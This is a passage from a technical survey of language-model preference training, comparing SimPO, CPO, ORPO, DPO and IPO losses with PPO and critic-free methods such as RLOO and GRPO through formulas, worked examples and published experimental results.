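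Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by it matters because longer text nearly always has a lower total probability. Since averages are much smaller than sums, $\beta$ has to be larger, usually 2 to 2.5, while DPO might use 0.01 to 0.1. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

SimPO's formula doesn't include the starting model. Meng and colleagues credit three other things with limiting drift: a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the tendency of pretrained models to learn new things without forgetting old ones. They measured a fairly small KL divergence from the starting model, but only on preferred responses from a held-out set, so they wouldn't have detected drift towards text that is neither a preferred nor a rejected response.

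Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, replace the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every response the same probability, so the handicap becomes zero. They add an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(y_w) - \beta\,\ell(y_l)\big) + \ell(y_w)\Big]$$

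Xu and colleagues prove that the first part of the CPO loss is an upper bound on a DPO loss, up to a constant. They assume the reference model is an ideal policy whose outputs follow the same distribution as the preferred data. In practice, DPO uses the starting model as its reference, so we can infer little from the theorem about how close CPO comes to ordinary DPO.

The second part does limit drift. Xu and colleagues derive it from a cap on the KL divergence between the preferred data and the policy, so it ties the policy to the preferred responses, not to the model it started from. With a dataset of translations, it would keep the policy translating well but would not specifically protect its other skills.

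Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes further and removes the separate fine-tuning stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, first fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on preferred responses alone. The log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too, since supervised training teaches the general style of a dialogue and has no term that pushes bad answers down. ORPO adds one. It takes $P(y)$, the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and compares the odds of the two responses:

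$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y_w) + \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 to 0.25 in the main runs, so the supervised term dominates. As in CPO, this term keeps the policy close to the preferred data. *RainbowPO* (2024) lists ORPO and CPO together for this reason, but notes that ORPO differs in averaging over length. ORPO can start from a pretrained model without instruction tuning, and staying close to that initial model would be undesirable anyway.

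### One pair under four losses

Suppose the preferred response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −24 under the reference model. The rejected response has 10 tokens, with −8 under the policy and −9 under the reference model. The last column gives the weight on the preference part of the gradient, before each loss applies its own scale:

| Loss and settings | Comparison | Inside the sigmoid | Weight |
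|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 4 against 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| CPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | −20 against −8 | −1.2 | 0.77 |
| ORPO | odds of 0.58 against 0.82 | −0.34 | 0.58 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | −1.0 against −0.8 | −1.4 | 0.80 |

DPO's margin is $+3\beta$, so it counts the pair as ranked correctly. Since training began, the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It is still about 160,000 times more likely to write the rejected response word for word, but under the reference model that factor was about 3.3 million. DPO keeps training on the pair, with less than half the maximum weight. Every token gets the same weight, so the preferred response, which is twice as long, gets twice the total weight.

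SimPO counts the same pair as misranked because the rejected response has the higher average log-probability. It gives the pair a weight of 0.80, and because it divides by length, each token in the short rejected response gets twice the weight of a token in the preferred one. The pair's weight falls to one half when the preferred average is ahead by $\gamma/\beta$, or 0.5, for example with averages of −0.7 and −1.2. The totals would then be −14 and −12, so the policy would still produce the rejected response more often. SimPO's average compares responses of unequal length more fairly, but it doesn't measure the probability of sampling them.

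IPO can also finish with the pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, at zero loss, the policy ranks a pair correctly by total probability only if the target $1/(2\tau)$ exceeds the reference model's bias towards the rejected response. Here that bias is 15, so a target of 5 would leave the rejected response ahead by 10.

Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implicit reward, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability.

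### What the first experiments found

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the "base" setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on 200,000 conversations (UltraChat) and then trained it on existing preference pairs (UltraFeedback). In the "instruct" setting, they started from the developers' chat versions of these models, sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. They tuned each method separately.

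The chat scores come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to 805 questions with its own, with a correction for length. GSM8K tests school mathematics. All figures are percentages:

| Loss | Reference model? | Chat, Mistral base | Chat, Llama 3 instruct | GSM8K, Mistral base | GSM8K, Llama 3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 8.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 68.7 |
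| DPO | Yes | 15.1 | 40.3 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| IPO | Yes | 11.8 | 35.6 | 27.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | Yes | 13.1 | 33.1 | 38.5 | 57.0 |
| CPO | No | 9.8 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | No | 14.7 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 64.6 |
| SimPO | No | 21.5 | 44.7 | 22.2 | 50.7 |

SimPO has the best chat scores, by more than the sampling error of about one point, but removing the reference model may not have caused the gain. When Meng and colleagues kept the reference model and only added length averaging to DPO, the Mistral base score rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, close to SimPO's score. On the Mistral instruct model, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO scored 32.1%. Averaging seems to help most when the preferred responses in the data are systematically longer.

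The preference data also mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. When a stronger reward model ranked the sampled responses, DPO's length-corrected win rate on the Llama instruct model rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. SimPO's rose to 53.7%, but without the length correction both methods scored 47.5%.

Dropping the reference model brought modest savings. On eight H100 GPUs, SimPO used about 10% less memory and took about 20% less time than a standard DPO program. That is close to what the earlier accounting predicts, since a frozen reference model takes 140 of DPO's 1,260 GB and one of its four units of arithmetic. The claim that DPO needs twice the memory of supervised training, made by Xu and colleagues and repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, holds only if one counts the weights alone. Hong and colleagues are right that ORPO halves the forward passes per batch, but they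 didn't time it, and the backward passes remain.

The ORPO paper reported strong results. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, won 71.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model on the first version of AlpacaEval. With supervised training and DPO instead, it won 50.6%. A Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-β, a DPO-trained model of the same size. With a reward model as judge, ORPO's win rate over DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data rose from 41.7% at 125 million parameters to 70.9% at 1.3 billion.

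However, the baselines may have been weak. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, it produced text they couldn't evaluate. In the table above, ORPO trails DPO on chat in both settings, even though Meng and colleagues started it from a fine-tuned model, which improved its scores. ORPO models also gave less varied answers to the same prompt than DPO models did.

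CPO has only been convincing on tasks close to translation, which it was designed for. Xu and colleagues trained 12 million parameters of a 13-billion-parameter translation model on about 22,000 sentence pairs, and the result matched or beat GPT-4 and competition winners on standard tests. The preferred translations were those that two automatic quality models scored highest, and those models were also two of the three metrics in the main comparison. *InPars+* (2025) has since applied CPO to synthetic data for search systems.

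### Tuning and later reruns

Removing a network from training has meant adding a hyperparameter to tune. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a typical search that tries seven values of $\beta$ for DPO and twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, then four learning rates on each method's two best settings. DPO therefore takes 15 runs and SimPO 20. Each SimPO run takes a fifth less time, but the whole search still takes slightly longer than DPO's. *Pre-DPO*'s own method keeps the reference model and tries to make it a better guide to the data.

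The recommended ranges haven't held up well. In *RePO* (2025), a rerun on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, SimPO kept improving as $\beta$ rose from 1 to 10, well past the suggested 2.5. Meng and colleagues had themselves moved to 10 for their later Llama runs. As $\beta$ grows with the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ held fixed, SimPO's smooth loss approaches a hinge:

$$\max\left(0,\ m - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} + \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

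where $m$ is the required difference between the averages. A pair that has cleared the margin then contributes nothing. *RePO* trains on this limit directly, which removes $\beta$, and got win rates of 51.1% and 66.6% on the two models, about the same as SimPO with a large $\beta$. The margin still needed careful tuning.

Other work tries to remove the tuning altogether. *SimPER* (2025) proposes a loss with no hyperparameters. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) attributes SimPO's difficulty to the interaction between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and replaces both with a single margin, which developers set before training from the distribution of reward gaps. Both papers report better results than their baselines, as do nearly all papers on these losses. But when Meng and colleagues carefully tuned the older variants, they found that many had no advantage over plain DPO.

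### Both responses can become less likely

A preference loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. This is known as likelihood displacement. It can happen even though the gradient includes a push towards the preferred response, because the same weights determine both probabilities and an update that lowers one can lower the other.

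Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: preferred, rejected and a third that isn't in the data. One weight affects all of them. Raising it by one unit multiplies the preferred answer's relative probability by $e$, leaves the rejected one's alone and multiplies the third one's by $e^3$. The loss favours raising this weight, because doing so widens the gap between the first two:

| Answer | Before | After |
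|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Third, not in the data | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses has grown by 1, so DPO's loss has fallen, but the policy now mostly generates responses that nobody has judged.

The risk seems greatest when the two responses are nearly identical, as in mathematics, where changing one token turns "2 + 2 = 4" into a rejected answer. Both responses share the text before the changed token, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on that text's probability cancel, and little remains to keep the correct working likely. Meng and colleagues offer displacement as one explanation for the drop on GSM8K, where DPO took the Llama instruct model from 68.7% to 49.8%. Other possible causes they list include the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatch in prompt format. They also found that raising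 SimPO's margin lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses.

The usual fix is to add a supervised term on the preferred response, which directly penalises any fall in that response's probability. CPO and ORPO have such a term built in, and on the Llama instruct model they lost between one and four points on GSM8K, while DPO and SimPO lost 18 or more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends DPO with this term for mathematics, code and logic. In the later Llama runs, however, adding the term to SimPO raised GSM8K from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the chat score from 53.7% to 41.4%. The term isn't always necessary, since KTO improved Mistral's GSM8K score by ten points without one.

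Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting. When Meng and colleagues varied SimPO's learning rate on the Llama instruct model, higher rates gave better chat scores but more forgetting on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. SimPO's loss has no reference model, so a low learning rate partly replaces the KL penalty in keeping the model close to its starting point.

### Responses can grow longer

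DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so long responses produce larger gradients and can dominate training. If people tended to prefer the longer response in each pair, the policy may learn to write longer responses as well as better ones. The effect is clearest when SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, is trained without that averaging. Its chat score with Mistral base fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO.

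Averaging doesn't stop responses from growing. In the Mistral base setting, DPO made answers on AlpacaEval 2 about 60% longer than the starting model's, and SimPO made them twice as long. In the Llama instruct setting, both losses made answers slightly shorter. The data probably explains the difference, because both responses in each instruct pair came from the same model and had similar lengths.

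Another fix, R-DPO, keeps the reference model and adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ inside DPO's sigmoid. This term lowers the loss on pairs whose preferred response is much longer, so the policy learns less from them. In Meng and colleagues' tests on the Mistral base model, R-DPO produced answers about 10% shorter than DPO's and raised the chat score from 15.1% to 17.4%.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

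In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later confirmed that it does. DPO's implicit reward is still a learned reward with its own errors, and the policy is the network that learns it.

SimPO's margin, $\gamma$, gives a smaller example. As $\gamma$ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Accuracy on stored pairs was the proxy, and past some point, improving it made the model's own writing worse. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

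*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) explains why the reference model inside an offline loss gives weaker protection against drift than a KL penalty. Its proof concerns IPO and uses three responses, one of which never appears in the data. Minimising the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the other two, so the policy can give any share of its probability to the missing response. If the reference model would never write that response, the KL divergence has no upper limit. In PPO, $\beta$ penalises drift in whatever the policy writes, whereas in an offline loss it affects only the stored responses.

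This makes $\beta$ an unreliable safety setting. Raising it reduced the measured KL divergence for both DPO and SimPO, but on Mistral base, lower values gave better chat scores despite more drift, perhaps because a weak starting model isn't worth staying close to. Developers can instead stop training early or collect new pairs from the policy as it changes. Collecting new pairs eventually gives the missing response a label, but the training loop then has to generate text again.

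## PPO and preference losses compared in experiments

Offline preference losses need far less compute than PPO, but they usually produce somewhat worse models in the studies that compare them, most of which test DPO. The size of PPO's lead depends heavily on the task, the data and how well each method is tuned.

### Can DPO end in places that PPO cannot?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that every policy PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are ones PPO cannot reach. "PPO" here means fitting a reward model to the preference pairs and then maximising the penalised objective exactly.

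The first half of the claim follows from DPO's derivation. The best policy for a reward model has an implicit reward that gives each pair of responses the same margin as the reward model does. The best policy for the best-fitting reward model therefore also has the lowest DPO loss.

The second half rests on one example with three responses and a single pair, in which people preferred the first response to the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for those two, and the reference model gives them equal probabilities, DPO's loss is

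$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if $a$ is small:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

PPO can't give the third response any probability, because the reference model gives it zero probability and PPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the reward.

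However, a language model gives every possible token some probability. Suppose the reference model gives the third response 0.01 and the others 0.495 each. The policy in the middle row still minimises DPO's loss, but now PPO can produce it too. The pair contains no information about the third response, so a reward model can fit the pair perfectly and still overrate that response. With $\beta$ at 0.1, PPO would end at the same policy if the reward model scored the third response 0.61 above the first and put the second far below both. That 0.61 gap would have to be 1.5 if the third response's reference probability were one in a million, and 4.8 if it were $10^{-20}$.

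The strict claim therefore holds only when the probability is exactly zero. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a general result consistent with this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO have the same solutions, however few responses the data covers. The counterexample still shows a difference, but only of degree. PPO drifts to the third response only if the reward model makes a large enough mistake, while DPO's loss, like IPO's in the previous section, is unaffected by the drift.

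Experiments can show which of the many possible solutions training finds. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where no reference probability needed to be zero. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO gave them low probabilities. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, but it probably doesn't fully explain the result. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their language-model runs, a reward lead of about 0.09 over the other responses would produce the same rise from 0.11 to 0.23.

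### Dialogue and safety

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which took no part in training, scored the results:

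| Method | OpenAssistant score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. Direct comparisons were less decisive. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's 42 times and worse 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human evaluators favoured PPO over DPO by 45% to 29%, but over iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%.

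The safety experiments used the SafeRLHF dataset, which labels each response as safe or unsafe. When both responses in a pair were safe, the researchers preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. The dataset's own evaluation models scored the results. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset:

| Method and data, Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
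|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO, all pairs, after fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs where both were unsafe | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs where both were safe | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO, all pairs | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, all pairs, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |
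| PPO, without pairs where both were unsafe | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| PPO, also without pairs where both were safe | −8.04 | 94.9% |

DPO depended much more than PPO on how well the starting model matched the data. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised its share of safe answers by 16 points, while PPO's share was above 99% with or without this step. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was less helpful.

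The last row is an exception to the abstract's claim that PPO surpasses the other methods in all cases. With both filters, PPO was less helpful and slightly less safe than DPO, and it often refused to answer. The filtered PPO runs may have started from a weaker model, so this result doesn't clearly show that DPO is better. The paper's main safety table also compares DPO trained on the doubly filtered data with PPO trained on all the data, which exaggerates PPO's advantage in helpfulness.

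### Code

The widest gaps came from programming problems, where test cases replace the reward model. On the APPS dataset, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests sorted them into preferred and rejected. If none of the five passed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset instead. The scores give the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five programs:

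| Code Llama size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13B | Supervised fine-tuning | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34B | Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
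| 34B | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

PPO made the models slightly worse at 7 billion parameters, but it helped more as they grew. Iterative DPO lowered the scores at every size.

CodeContests has harder problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode-41B, DeepMind's system from 2022. AlphaCode was ahead on the validation problems, 21.0% to 19.7%. The test result is the paper's best known, but it doesn't compare PPO with DPO, and AlphaCode started from a different model. The supervised fine-tuned version of the same 34-billion-parameter model, which solved 15.2% of the test problems, is a better baseline for measuring PPO's contribution.

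Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none. After one pass over pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the ordinary DPO model mostly wrote meaningless fragments. Its zero reflects a failed run and is weak evidence about how well DPO could do on code. The mismatch between the model and the data probably contributed. On APPS, when the researchers started a 13-billion-parameter model from its pretrained version instead of a fine-tuned one, DPO's average score fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

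### Tuning can reverse the order

Xu and colleagues got these results with a modified version of PPO. They added three changes one at a time and measured the effect of each. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The second increases the batch size from 64 responses to 512, which makes each update less noisy. The third is the averaged reference model described earlier.

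| Method | Dialogue score, 7B | APPS introductory, 34B | APPS competition, 34B | CodeContests, 1,000 tries, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + averaged reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

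The changes made little difference on dialogue but decided the outcome on code, where basic PPO, without the changes, solved 18.0% of the introductory problems and iterative DPO solved 34.2%. A team that tried only basic PPO could reasonably have concluded that DPO was better.

The researchers gave DPO less attention, varying its batch size and $\beta$ but reporting only one learning rate, which matters a lot for preference losses, as the previous section described. The search over $\beta$ helped show that PPO relied little on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, PPO's dialogue score was 0.705 instead of 0.718, and its average on APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model was 13.0% instead of 15.1%.

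### The data matters more than the algorithm

Xu and colleagues asked which algorithm performs better. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with other choices. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, which scored 56.8 on average over six categories drawn from 11 benchmarks.

| Choice | What they compared | Effect on the average |
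|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Best and worst of 14 datasets, with DPO | 61.0 against 51.5 |
| Algorithm | PPO instead of DPO, on five datasets | +0.1 to +1.2, mean +0.7 |
| Reward model | 70B instead of 13B, trained on the same data | +0.6 |
| Prompts for PPO | Adding mathematics and coding prompts | −0.3 to −0.7 |

They rank the four in this order. Data is clearly first, but the algorithm and the reward model are too close to rank with confidence. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels average separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. The worst was a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on those votes made the model much less safe.

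Some choices had large effects on a single skill. The larger reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%. Using it with prompts from the GSM8K training set raised accuracy to 62%, compared with 46% before preference training. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can use prompts like these without labelled responses.

The gap between PPO and DPO, which averaged 0.7 points in PPO's favor, also varied by skill. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, while DPO was ahead by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO led by 2.3 points on safety, but almost all of that lead came from one dataset, the Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO lost less of the starting model's safety. On the other four datasets, DPO was ahead by 0.2 points on average.

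PPO's lead over DPO is statistically significant across the five datasets, but individual runs are noisy. Ivison and colleagues report an average of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in one table and 61.7 for the same setup in another. This half-point difference between runs is nearly as large as PPO's average lead. With Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1, although the paper's text reverses the order.

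### Fresh samples or a separate reward model

Unlike offline DPO, PPO trains on responses sampled during training and uses a separate reward model, a critic and a clipped objective. To find out which of these differences produces PPO's lead, researchers have compared online and offline versions of the same preference loss, neither of which uses PPO's critic or clipped objective.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training using IPO's loss. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled the preference data and evaluated the final policies. Offline training used those pairs directly. Online training first used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses. Both policies had 770 million parameters.

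At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online version generally did better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. This was despite a search over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline version, while the online version used one setting throughout. So an online method can beat an offline one without PPO's critic or clipping.

The researchers then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the policy saw the same responses with the same labels, but it did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the datasets and came close to the online result only on the Chatbot Arena data. The preference model's labels and a wide range of responses therefore weren't enough, and the policy also needed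 feedback on what it was writing at the time. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

Training the offline learner on better responses didn't help either. When both responses in each pair came from a fully trained online policy, the learner improved only slightly on its starting model. It improved more when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

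Swamy and colleagues tested the other candidate, the reward model. They compared offline and online DPO on Pythia models trained to summarise posts. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's with the same loss, settings and number of gradient steps.

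This is surprising because the reward model learned everything it knew from the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues think the explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the data teaches a judge more reliably than it teaches a writer. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that does well under the judge. Three findings fit this account:

- Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards, although both started from the same model and used the same data.
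- A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of the same size.
- The online advantage shrank to about one point when summaries were only two words long. It vanished when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one particular human summary, so that judging required knowing the answer.

Another possible explanation for the result of the two-word test is that very short answers give the policy's writing fewer ways to differ from the data, so the policy has less to gain from fresh samples.

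A further experiment by Swamy and colleagues connects the two explanations. They made a dataset of the starting model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. Training on new samples from the same starting model, labelled by the reward model, was no better than offline DPO. A reward model adds little when the responses are similar to those people or GPT-4o have already labelled. But when they sampled summaries from the policy after DPO and labelled them with the reward model, another round of DPO improved the policy again. The reward model was useful because it could score responses that the policy had only just learned to write. Fresh samples and a reward model therefore help most when used together, and iterative DPO can use both.

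*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) found a similar pattern in protein models. It compared online and offline DPO on one protein, allowing each the same number of calls to a scoring program. With 100 calls, they did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity of 0.708 out of 1, while offline DPO never got past 0.57.

Iterative DPO's failure on code is harder to explain this way, because it had fresh samples and nearly perfect labels. But when all five programs the model wrote for a problem failed, Xu and colleagues paired a failure with a solution the model hadn't written. PPO could learn from such a problem without outside solutions, though only by making the failed programs less likely.

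### What happens at equal compute

None of the language-model comparisons above used the same amount of compute for PPO and DPO. Tang and colleagues matched KL divergence instead, and say they didn't treat compute as a main factor. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days after about ten hours of training the reward model. PPO led by 1.2 points on that dataset but, if both methods ran on the same number of chips, used about nine times as much compute, counting the reward model.

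A faster version of PPO gives a rougher but fairer comparison. Generation took more than 95% of PPO's time, so Ivison and colleagues tried generating responses to 256 or 512 prompts at once instead of 64:

| Method | Training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 64 prompts at a time | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| PPO, 256 at a time, four responses per prompt | 32 hours | 61.4 |
| PPO, 512 at a time, one response per prompt | 12 hours | 61.1 |
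| DPO | 9 hours | 61.0 |

The PPO times exclude the ten hours for the reward model. At 12 hours, PPO led DPO by 0.1 points, far less than the difference between two runs of the same setup. The extra quality came mostly from updating the policy before it had written many more responses, which is the time-consuming part. A developer with a fixed budget might gain more from better preference data, since switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 3.2 points.

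Online preference methods also spend compute on generating responses. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), three such methods generated 8 to 16 responses per prompt in each round, and a judge made 16 to 20 evaluations. Ivison and colleagues' standard PPO generated one response per prompt. Iterative methods can use hardware more efficiently by generating a whole round's responses in large batches, but they still need more compute than offline DPO.

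Recent work has measured parts of this trade-off. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) plots accuracy against GPU-hours for PPO and GRPO, but not for DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) shows how much compute tuning can add to a method that supposedly needs little. Its DPO experiments, on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, used 11,849 GPU-hours, more than a quarter of them for evaluation. A full comparison at equal compute would have to include the compute used to tune each method.

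### Judges and model sizes

Many of these results depend on automatic judges related to the training signal. For example, GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels and also judges AlpacaEval 2. Ivison and colleagues found that weakening PPO's KL penalty kept raising the AlpacaEval 2 score while accuracy on GSM8K fell. Over three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but the IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and the GSM8K score peaked at the end of it. Choosing a model by AlpacaEval 2 alone would have led to a worse model and overstated PPO's advantage, which averaged 3.4 points on that benchmark.

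Xu and colleagues did not use the safety evaluators in training, but the evaluators come from the same project as the preference data. If the evaluators and the reward model make the same errors, those errors raise PPO's scores more than DPO's, because PPO searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. Length may also have biased the dialogue tests, where GPT-4 judged only which response was more helpful, with no correction for length. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that length explained part of the preference for their PPO summaries.

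The policies in these experiments had between 770 million and 34 billion parameters, and the trends with size were inconsistent. PPO's gains on code were larger at 34 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but they couldn't tell whether it would close.

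## Replacing the critic with averages over sampled responses

Online DPO showed that a policy can benefit from fresh samples without a critic. Critic-free methods keep PPO's loop of sampling and scoring, but estimate the expected reward by averaging the rewards of other sampled responses instead of training a critic to predict it. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a policy that answers a question correctly in two of eight attempts has an estimated reward of 0.25 on that question. Dropping the critic frees the memory it used, which was 44% of the total in the 70-billion-parameter example.

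### Ways to compute the baseline

Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses to a prompt, with rewards $r_1$ to $r_K$. Their mean is $\bar r$ and their standard deviation is $s$. The main methods differ in what they subtract from each reward and what they divide by:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy one | $r_1 - r_{\text{greedy}}$ |
| RLOO | $K$ | $r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$ |
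| GRPO | $K$ | $(r_i - \bar r)/s$ |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 or more | $(g_t - m)/S$ |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | $K$ | $(r_i - \bar r)/S$ |

ReMax compares a sampled response with the greedy one, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable token. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistics of the whole batch, often a thousand responses or more, instead of those of one group. Here $m$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation over that batch, and $g_t$ is the reward minus the KL penalties from token $t$ onwards.

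For a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the formulas give:

| Calculation | Successful response | Each failed response |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax, if the greedy response fails | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, if the greedy response succeeds | 0 | −1 |
| Reward minus the group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
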